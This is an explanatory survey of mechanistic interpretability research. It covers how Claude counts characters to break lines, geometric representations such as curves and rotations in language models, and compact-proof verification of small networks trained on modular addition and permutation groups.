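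Unlike the programmer, a language model does not receive the lengths of its tokens or the line width. Claude has to infer the width from earlier lines, where each break shows that one word fitted and the next did not. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and at every width Claude predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

### Ten features along one curve

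The researchers started with features, the learned units that Anthropic also used to study how a model computes 36 + 59. In a dictionary of 10 million features, they found ten that track the number of characters in the line. One is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and another when it has about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them.

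This overlap suggested that the features were pieces of something continuous. The researchers averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six directions held 95% of the variance. In these directions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three, much like the number helix in GPT-J. A smooth curve or surface like this, along which a quantity varies, is called a manifold. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. Individual tokens follow it less closely than the averages do, and probes that read the count after layer 1 had a typical error of 5 characters.

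Two experiments showed that Claude uses these six directions. When the researchers set them to zero in one early layer, Claude's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and barely changed elsewhere. The researchers also changed the count in the "aluminum" example by replacing one average with another:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 characters + average for c characters.

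The researchers changed only the part of the activation within the six directions, at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers. This was enough to change whether Claude broke the line.

### Why a curve works better than a line or 150 directions

Claude could in principle give each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others. That would take 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no closer to 43 than to 143, so a slight error in the estimate could be as harmful as a large one.

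If the counts lay along a single straight line, they would need a minimum spacing to keep 42 distinguishable from 43, and with 150 of them the vector for the last would be far longer than the vector for the first. Transformers also rescale vectors before each layer processes them, which removes most of the information in a vector's length. A linear probe can still predict the count from Claude's activations very accurately (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). Gurnee and colleagues point out that this accuracy does not mean the counts lie on a line, since a linear probe can also recover a steadily increasing value from a curve.

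A straight line also makes it hard to compare two counts. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and it reads most from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. If the count and the width were each a single number, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 would give 2,100 with a width of 50 and 3,360 with a width of 80, although the second line of text is barely half full.

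With circles, a head can rotate one quantity before comparing it with the other. In a simplified version, suppose that a circle makes one full turn every 150 characters, so each character is worth 2.4 degrees. A head that rotates the count i forward by 8 characters and compares it with the width k gets the score

cos(2.4° × (i + 8 − k)).

The score is highest when exactly 8 characters remain, whatever the width. But it falls slowly on either side of that peak. Adding a faster circle, with five turns every 150 characters, makes the peak much sharper:

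| Characters remaining | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.88 | −0.81 | 0.07 |
| 38 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.31 |

The fast circle also moves neighbouring counts about five times further apart, but it creates a false peak at 38, where it has completed a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found similar false peaks in Claude, which they call ringing. Attention heads can still work despite these peaks because softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention, gives a disproportionately large share to the highest score.

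The researchers argue that a rippled curve like this is the best compromise when many values have to fit into few dimensions. They started with an ideal table of similarities, in which each count resembles only its neighbours, and computed its closest approximation in five dimensions, which had ripples and ringing. For a circular arrangement, the best approximation consists of the strongest waves in a Fourier transform. Waves fit Claude's curve nearly as well as PCA does, explaining at most 10% less of the variance with the same number of components. They also explain why an attention head can slide the curve along itself with a simple rotation, which is impossible for most curves that bend this much.

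### Attention heads that detect the end of the line

Each line-break token represents the width of the line it ends. Gurnee and colleagues report that, in the residual stream, the directions for a character count and an equal line width are only loosely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After certain attention heads, called "boundary heads", apply their query and key weights, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count aligns best with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

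One boundary head is not enough to tell how many characters remain in the line, because its output is nearly the same for some quite different distances. Head 0, for example, responds similarly when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. Its output changes most from 0 to 10 and from 15 to 20 characters, while the outputs of two other heads in the same layer change most from 10 to 20 and from 5 to 15. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions with the distances evenly spaced. After finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist. Changing the position on this curve also changed whether Claude broke the line.

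Claude then combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, the two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions. On a graph of characters remaining against word length, the words that exactly fit lie on a straight line, and the words on one side of it are too long, so the line should break before them. In Claude's activations, a plane in three dimensions separates the two cases in the same way. The researchers fitted the plane to averages and tested it on real data, where it had an AUC of 0.91. This means that, given a random place where the line should break and a random place where it should not, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Claude predicts a different next word from the one in the text.

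### Estimating the count

Counting the characters on the line is the most complicated stage, though a programmer would find it the easiest. A program could count them exactly by adding up the lengths of the tokens on the line, but Claude combines rough estimates from several attention heads.

The heads that contribute to the count in the earliest layer follow a similar pattern. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the previous line break. Later it spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. Let s be the number of tokens before the change and r the largest number of tokens it can cover. Since a token averages about four characters, the head's output is roughly

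- 4 × s characters while it attends to the line break, and
- 4 × (s + r) characters once it no longer attends to the line break at all,

with a correction if the tokens it covers are longer or shorter than average. A head with s = 4 and r = 8 would contribute an estimate of 16 characters near the start of the line and 48 further along. Alone, this is little more than a guess about whether the line is short or long. Other heads switch at different points, so their sum is much more precise. Five heads in the earliest layer estimate the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the next layer refine that estimate, and 11 heads from the two layers together reach 0.97.

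These heads also have other uses, which can interfere with the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of them attend to the string "@@" in git diffs, which list changes to code. In a diff, it marks a sensible place to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, where it has no such meaning, the heads still attended to it, and Claude no longer predicted the line break reliably.

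The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs had a much larger effect. Nearly all of these were associated with code or used as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. The researchers looked for these errors because of their description of the heads, since the three-step program gives no reason to expect them.

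### How much of the three-step program is in the network

Claude represents the count, the width, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word, and it computes them in the order expected from the program. When researchers change the count or the number remaining, the output changes as expected. These results are much stronger evidence that Claude follows the program than correct line breaks alone would be.

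The network has close counterparts to subtraction and comparison, but describing them briefly requires a primitive such as "rotate" as well as the usual arithmetic. It has no close counterpart to the programmer's method of counting. The method it uses instead is still fairly compact, because two settings per head and a correction for token length describe most of what the five heads do. However, the R² figures measure the heads' real outputs, so they do not show how accurate the formula would be if it replaced the heads.

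The short description leaves out other parts of the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width or give more weight to recent lines. They also did not study how it handles uncertainty about the count, text whose width varies, or special cases such as links. Words that span several tokens complicate the final decision in ways the researchers could not identify.

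The program also implies a simple rule for uncertain predictions: take the probability of every word that is too long to fit and give it to the line break. Claude does not seem to follow this rule, because its predictions at the end of a line differed from its predictions for the same text without line breaks in ways that the rule does not explain. The experiments test the steps one at a time, so it is unknown how often a complete program built from them would agree with Claude.

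### Features, curves and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. One can specify a count by listing the active features and their strengths, or by giving a position on the curve. Likewise, one can describe a boundary head by listing how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature, or by saying how far the head rotates one curve relative to the other.

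The descriptions differ in length. If ten features represent the count and ten represent the width, listing their interactions takes 100 numbers for each head. With six directions for each quantity, a general rule for comparing them takes 6 × 6 = 36 numbers. If we know that the rule slides one curve along the other, a single number, the offset, is roughly enough. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax". They mean that a feature description can be true but needlessly complicated, because it breaks one structure into many pieces.

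Describing the count as a curve shortens the description less once the definitions are included, because the curve still needs six directions, each thousands of numbers long, compared with ten for the features. The rotation shortens it more, because the same operation describes several attention heads. This is good evidence that an unfamiliar primitive can shorten the description of a real model, and that a long list of features does not by itself show that a computation is complicated.

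The researchers needed the features to find the curve. They first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They did not know to separate the line width from the character count, or that Claude represents the width only at line breaks, and they used their early probes to look for a straight line. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers plotted them against counts in specially prepared text.

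Gurnee and colleagues say that the geometric method takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for continuous quantities that people already know how to measure. Character counts are ideal because a computer can label every token. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they used only features. They call their result an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and ask for methods to find such structures automatically.

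Such methods may find a different number of features depending on the tool. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and found that dividing the circle into more, narrower pieces slightly improved the autoencoders' training score. A larger dictionary could therefore make the same curve look more complicated. Gurnee and colleagues found little sign of this in Claude, where dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges. They did find some splitting, with three features that all covered about 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to the line's width.

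The fragmentation looks worse in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers and examined curves for quantities such as temperature and years. The autoencoders spread each curve over many partly redundant features, more than its number of dimensions required. For years, some features fired every ten years and others tracked the decade. As with the heuristic neurons, labeling each feature separately would not show that they belong together.

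Bhalla and colleagues tried to regroup the features automatically by looking for those that tend to fire together or exclude one another, after allowing for how often each one fires. Their method recovered curves they already knew about, including those for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They describe the method as a workaround and consider it unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* adds that researchers also need to know what the model does with the curves. In the line-breaking study, the model rotates them, and identifying that rotation shortened the description the most.

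### Attempts to reproduce the curve in open models

Outside researchers cannot examine Claude's weights, so they have looked for the same structure in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of models. Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78% of the line breaks, Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters predicted 61% to 68%, and GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20%. Pythia-410m predicted 64%, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 20%, so size does not explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data, and how much formatted text it contained, probably matter more.

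They also trained linear probes to read the count at each layer, and applied PCA to the average activations at the best one.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

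The stronger models have smooth, ordered curves like Claude's, but in these models three directions hold about as much of the variance as six do in Claude. Their best layer is never among the first two, whereas Claude's count is already accurate after layer 1. Every Gemma 3 model tested predicted at least 64% of the line breaks, even though the linear probe did poorly on Gemma 3 4B, so a weak probe result doesn't mean that a model cannot count.

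Some of these differences may come from how the models were tested. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, but Sinii and Balagansky used only one. If the width is always 150, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a probe that reads one also reads the other. The later layers might therefore represent the characters remaining instead of the count. Sinii and Balagansky also report that the curves in the stronger models make one turn about every 155 characters. With only one width, it is impossible to tell whether that period comes from the models or from the line length.

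Sinii and Balagansky also looked for count features in existing sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they found features that each respond most strongly at a particular position, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters. Together, the selected features closely reproduced the curve. But the automatically generated labels for these features often sounded plausible and left out their role in counting. Automatic systems usually label a feature from passages where it fires, and those passages don't show how many characters into the line it fires. Someone who relied on the labels could conclude that these models have no counting mechanism.

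The experiments reproduce how Claude stores the count but not how it uses it, since Sinii and Balagansky did not look for boundary heads or change the count to see whether the line breaks moved. Simple word statistics can produce such a curve without any algorithm, as they can the periodic peaks in number embeddings. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words such as the names of years, for which the chance of two appearing together depends mainly on how far apart they are in time. They proved that this pattern alone places the words on a rippled curve in simple word embeddings, which record only how often words occur together. The proof does not cover character counts, which are not words, but it shows why the rotation and the interventions in Claude are stronger evidence of an algorithm than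 the shape of the curve.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves representing other quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. One direction held more than 90% of the variance for bracket nesting depth and for table column. Indentation in Python code needed two or three directions. The size of a number, measured by its power of ten, needed four or five, and the values did not follow a clear order.

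The result for brackets is less convincing than it looks. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so one direction can hold most of the variance just by separating 0 from everything else. Probes for bracket depth also reached 99% accuracy on their training data but only 53% to 57% on new data.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the values when it computes its queries. For indentation, some heads in Qwen3 4B rearranged the values strongly but kept them in order, as the boundary heads in Claude do. The Gemma models represented indentation just as accurately, but their heads rearranged the values much less. For the size of numbers, the heads in Qwen3 4B that rearranged the values most did not keep them in order. Swapping the main directions between tokens made the probes much less accurate for every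 quantity, but they did not test whether the swaps changed what the models wrote.

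## Small networks with several rival descriptions, and proof length as a test

Nobody has a full list of what any component of a large language model does, so a wrong description is hard to tell from an incomplete one. This is easier with small networks trained on a single known function, because researchers can train hundreds of them, run each on every possible input, and compare several descriptions of the same weights.

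The function they have studied most is modular addition. A typical network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs, and a trained network gives the correct answer for all of them, whichever method it uses.

### Clock and Pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023 and found that it places each number on several circles, as GPT-J does. Each circle has a frequency f, the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to 59. With k = 2πf/59, the number a sits at the point (cos ka, sin ka). In the method that later became known as Clock, which Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get (cos k(a + b), sin k(a + b)). It then gives each possible answer c the score

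Clock score = cos(k(a + b − c)).

The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second method, Pizza, in networks whose attention is fixed and can only average the two points. The average is

cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)).

This point lies in the direction of half the sum, or exactly opposite it. The MLP then doubles the angle, which gives the same result in both cases. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies towards 3, and doubling gives 6. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies towards 1, and doubling gives 2, which is 14 − 12. The score is

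Pizza score = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the method fail for numbers on opposite sides of the clock face. The midpoint between 3 and 9, for example, is the centre, which has no direction. A network gets around this by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

The factor also distinguishes the methods, since only Pizza scores depend on the difference between a and b. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a fixed-attention network that should have used Pizza. The Clock formula fitted the network's scores better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86.

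They traced the discrepancy to a smaller wave in each neuron, usually with twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c)). When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the term supports the right answer just where Pizza is weak. The network therefore has a Pizza mechanism with a correction that makes its output look like Clock. Someone who fitted formulas only to the output would have chosen the wrong mechanism.

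Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock mechanism does not arise in trained networks at all. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had released, grouped the neurons by frequency, and applied PCA to the neurons' inputs. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as averages of two points on a circle would, whereas the Clock mechanism would have put them on the circle itself.

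Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The neurons in networks with fixed and with learned attention responded most strongly to nearly the same pairs of numbers. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions, and adding coordinates together flattens that torus into the disc. The researchers' proof that Clock can't occur applies only to modular addition. It assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, which earlier studies had found to be a good approximation in the first layer.

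### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

Gavin McCracken and colleagues had already proposed a single template for all these networks in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They based it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

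Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. On a 12-hour clock, the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 are a coset because they are all divisible by 3. A wave that repeats every three hours equals 1 at these hours and −0.5 at all the others, so a neuron that fires when the wave is positive detects the coset exactly.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets because its only factors are 1 and itself, but a wave can still pick out a set that is close to one. On a 13-hour clock, a wave with four cycles has the value 1 at hour 0, 0.89 at hours 3 and 10, 0.57 at 6 and 7, and 0.12 at 4 and 9. It is negative at the other six hours. The seven positive hours are those within three steps of 0 in either direction, where each step is 3 hours. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this an approximate coset. Its members have similar but not equivalent effects on the neuron.

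In their template, the network picks a few frequencies at random. For each one, it has neurons that fire on approximate cosets containing the answer. Many wrong answers fit one frequency fairly well, but only the right answer fits all of them perfectly. If there are m frequencies and the modulus is n, the total score is

h(c) = the sum of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n) over the m frequencies.

The right answer scores m. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with probability at least ρ, it beats every other answer by more than δm if

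m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For a modulus of n = 59, four frequencies are enough for an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1), and for n = 5,900, eight are enough. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers found the same logarithmic growth when they counted the frequencies in trained networks of several designs. When the modulus was 66, which does have exact cosets, networks of all these designs tended to learn the frequencies that produce them.

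A single-layer network with no learned input embedding used all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding a second layer or an embedding reduced this to a few. The researchers don't know why, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

The template covers both Clock and Pizza because it doesn't specify how the network turns waves in a and b into a wave in a + b, which is the step where they differ. Each network therefore needs a further description of that step.

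### An MLP that computes an area

In the fixed-attention networks, the MLP performs the missing step. Earlier studies determined what this layer does by running it on every input, which explains no more than a table of answers would. Yip and colleagues looked for a shorter description of its 512 neurons.

They found that nearly all of a typical neuron's input varied at a single frequency, and so did its effect on the scores. Each neuron had an input angle φ, which determined where on the circle it responded most strongly, and an output angle of almost exactly 2φ. The angles of neurons with the same frequency were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

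The neurons use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, each neuron contributes roughly

ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ),

multiplied by a weight. If there were infinitely many neurons, one for every angle, their sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

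where φ runs from −π to π. This is the score the network needs. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral as a student might estimate the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its weight as the width.

This reading shortens the description of the layer from about 60,000 numbers to about 1,500. The longer description lists each neuron's responses to the 59 possible inputs and its effects on the 59 possible answers. Under this reading, each neuron needs only a frequency, an angle and a width, and the formula generates the rest, apart from small errors and the secondary waves.

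Yip and colleagues also used the formula to bound the layer's error without running the layer on every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the error in each rectangle has a bound that depends on how far the rectangle extends from the neuron's angle. Adding up these bounds takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the total holds for all inputs. For the four frequencies in their main network, the bound on relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70. Assuming that the integral is zero would give a relative error of 1, so the bound is somewhat informative, but the actual error was only 0.03 to 0.05. The bound is loose because it doesn't account for overestimates in some places partly offsetting underestimates in others.

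The account fits many other networks, though not all. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 0.1 for 82% of those frequencies. The median guarantee in these cases was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a simple bound that does not use the account.

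### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Yip and colleagues took their test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The test is based on the idea that the better someone understands a network, the less work it should take to prove that it performs well.

The central tool is a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the minimum may be too low to be useful, but it must never exceed the true accuracy. The record of the verifier's steps is a proof, so a faster verifier gives a shorter proof. Verifiers range from one that immediately returns 0%, which is always valid, to one that tests every input and returns the exact accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the tightness of the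 guarantee to measure an explanation's accuracy and the compactness of the proof to measure its simplicity, and notes a trade-off between the two.

Every explanation is measured by the running time needed to prove a guarantee with it, so researchers can compare rival vocabularies without the unknown constant in the invariance theorem. But a short description doesn't always lead to a short proof. For example, instructions for retraining a network can be a short description of it, but they don't speed up a proof about it.

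Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. All use the same simple method. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers in a list are 30 and 31, most of the attention goes to 31.

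There are about 17 million possible lists. The researchers shortened the proof by showing that correct answers on some lists guarantee correct answers on others. Attention produces a weighted average, so if a network is correct on 12, 30, 12, 25 and 7, 30, 7, 25, along with their reorderings, it must also be correct on 12, 30, 7, 25. The proof then has to check only lists with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof uses the fact that the attention a number gets hardly depends on the last number in the list. It groups all the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst case for that group.

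| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| The same, with much smaller numbers grouped | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The last column estimates how many values one would still have to measure to determine the network's behaviour if the explanation were correct. Knowing how the network's parts fit together made the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduction in length was only sixteenfold and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Proofs that treat attention as depending on a single direction were equally long, but they gave tighter guarantees for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth.

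### Errors with no known structure

Gross and colleagues could not make the proof much shorter because of what they call structureless errors. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each close to a very simple one. Replacing the final product with its simplest approximation causes only a small error. But simplifying the four matrices separately requires a bound that covers the worst way their errors could combine. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee becomes worthless.

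The difficulty is familiar from statistics. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is usually around 10, because most of them cancel. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 100.

The researchers speculate that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, a short description of a network could be accurate in practice yet leave out a remainder that is harmless but impossible to summarise. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the remainder is harmless, but this is close to running the network. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, the approach of Hilton's colleagues at the Alignment Research Center.

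### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

Proof length has been most informative for networks that learn to combine permutations, or ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form a group called S5. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of permutations, x and y, and must output the permutation that results from combining them. Two research teams studied the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, and reached different conclusions.

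Bilal Chughtai and colleagues described the network in terms of representations, which turn each permutation into a matrix so that combining permutations becomes multiplying matrices. A representation that can't be split into smaller ones is called irreducible. The researchers observed that each neuron's weights come from the entries of one irreducible representation. They concluded that the network multiplies the matrices of the two input permutations and selects the permutation whose matrix matches the product.

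Dashiell Stander and colleagues described the network's computation in terms of cosets. A typical coset in S5 contains the 24 permutations that move a particular object to a particular place. In their account, each neuron is inactive if the answer belongs to its coset, and otherwise activates and favours the permutations outside that coset. Enough neurons together rule out every permutation except the answer.

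Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, could not get a useful guarantee from either account. The representation account doesn't explain how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices, so it gives no faster way to check that step. The verifier they built from the coset account returned a guarantee of 0% for every network. That account specifies when a neuron's input should be zero but not what its other values should be, so the verifier has to use the worst case for them.

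Both teams had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues found the missing structure in small sets of vectors. In the most common representation of S5, these vectors are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, like the four corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Every permutation of five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the five points in the same way.

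The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of corners, b and b′. Let R(g) be the matrix for a permutation g, and let a be a fixed vector. Together, these neurons give each candidate answer z the score

score(z) = −Σ [b · R(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)],

where the sum covers all pairs of corners and x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ changes nothing, and the first bracket is simply b · b′. This product is large only when b and b′ are the same corner, and in that case the ReLU factor is zero. For two different corners the product is negative, so the minus sign at the front turns it into support for z. A wrong answer moves some corners onto others, which makes some of the products large and lowers the score.

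The formula depends on x, y and z only through the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹. A network that followed it exactly would therefore get every pair right by the same margin, or none, and a verifier would need to test only one pair instead of 14,400. Their verifier uses this in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network on one pair and records how far the right answer leads.
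3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones for each pair.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Testing a network on every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The new verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks.

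The new account also explains why the earlier ones looked right, since a list of weights fits the corner description exactly when it satisfies both earlier descriptions. It accounts for a result that Chughtai's group had left unexplained, which is that networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional irreducible representations much more often than the other. The more common one needs a set of only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

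### The networks that did not fit

The verifier's guarantees were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the formula. In some, the vector a differed from neuron to neuron. These networks tended to have larger weights and less confident answers, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. The researchers suspect that these networks approximate the full sum using only some of its terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%.

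All 100 networks had the same design and learned the same function almost perfectly, yet a description that compresses half of them fails for most of the rest. Those networks may still have short descriptions. Where the vector a varies, it stays within two dimensions, so some structure remains to be explained. Wu and colleagues also caution that a useless guarantee is only weak evidence against an account, because the verifier's assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

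Wu and colleagues found that experiments on a network's internals can be weak evidence for an account of how it works. Stander's group had supported the coset account by altering the network, for example by swapping its two sets of input weights, reversing their signs, and replacing ReLU with an absolute value. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, which cannot use cosets of the kind the account requires because 53 is prime. Every change had the same kind of effect as before. Reversing the sign of one set of weights reduced accuracy to zero in both cases, and using absolute values improved both networks' predictions. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to support it over the alternatives.

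### Networks that remember only a coset

Cosets have proved more useful for describing what a network remembers. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave networks sequences of 100 permutations and asked for the combined result after each one, which is like following a ball in a shell game. This is much harder than combining two permutations, because order matters and the sequence is long.

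Transformers trained with the main method usually got the first few results right and then settled at a fixed level of partial accuracy. In one test, the permutations came from a group of 12 that divides into three classes of four. Later in the sequence, a transformer predicted the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact permutation only 24.98% of the time, almost exactly one in four. The group of all 24 permutations of four objects divides into two classes of 12, and accuracy was about one in 12 when the class was right. For another group, with three classes of eight, accuracy was about one in eight.

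In these cases, the class is the information that does not depend on the order of the sequence. With four objects, for example, it is whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which one can find by counting. Shuffling the earlier permutations hardly changed the transformers' predictions. Zhang and Li proved that the best possible accuracy without using the order approaches one divided by the class size as the sequence gets longer. A transformer they trained for 5 million updates still became unreliable after the ninth position.

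The network finds the class and chooses evenly among its members. This short description is unusually complete because it predicts the mistakes as well as the correct answers, whereas a description based on the task alone would have been wrong about most of the later answers. However, this short description only covers what information the transformer has, and doesn't explain how it calculates the class.

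Recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a memory, did better. Many learned in stages, narrowing the answer to smaller and smaller cosets before reaching nearly perfect accuracy. Six were trained on the 60 permutations of five objects that need an even number of swaps. At one stage, all six tracked the positions of two particular objects. This left three possible arrangements of the others, and the networks' accuracy was about one third.

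Zhang and Li looked for this memory in the networks' activations. The two objects have 20 possible arrangements. In four of the six networks, the average activations for these arrangements lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each new permutation rotated it. When the researchers copied only the three directions containing the dodecahedron from one sequence into another, the later predictions followed the copied positions at least 90% of the time. Copying everything else left the original positions in place. The rotation summarises how the averages move under all 60 permutations, although it is an odd primitive for a program that follows shuffled objects. It does not describe how individual activations vary around these averages.

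### From small networks to language models

These studies provide little evidence about how often an unfamiliar vocabulary will shorten the description of a language model. Even among small networks trained identically on one function, the best account covered only about half of the networks. A language model does thousands of things with the same weights, and a description of one of them has to remain accurate while the model is also doing the others.

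Proofs are also much harder to obtain at that scale. Gross and colleagues could list every input and its right answer, but researchers can't list every possible text, and no formula gives the right next word. Someone also has to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one list of features. The researchers tested it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, and obtained meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

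The main source of error in their MLP analysis is that several features usually act on a neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total. Penalising these overlaps while training the crosscoder raised that share to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing activations. This makes the description easier to reason about, but the errors are still too large for a proof about the whole model.

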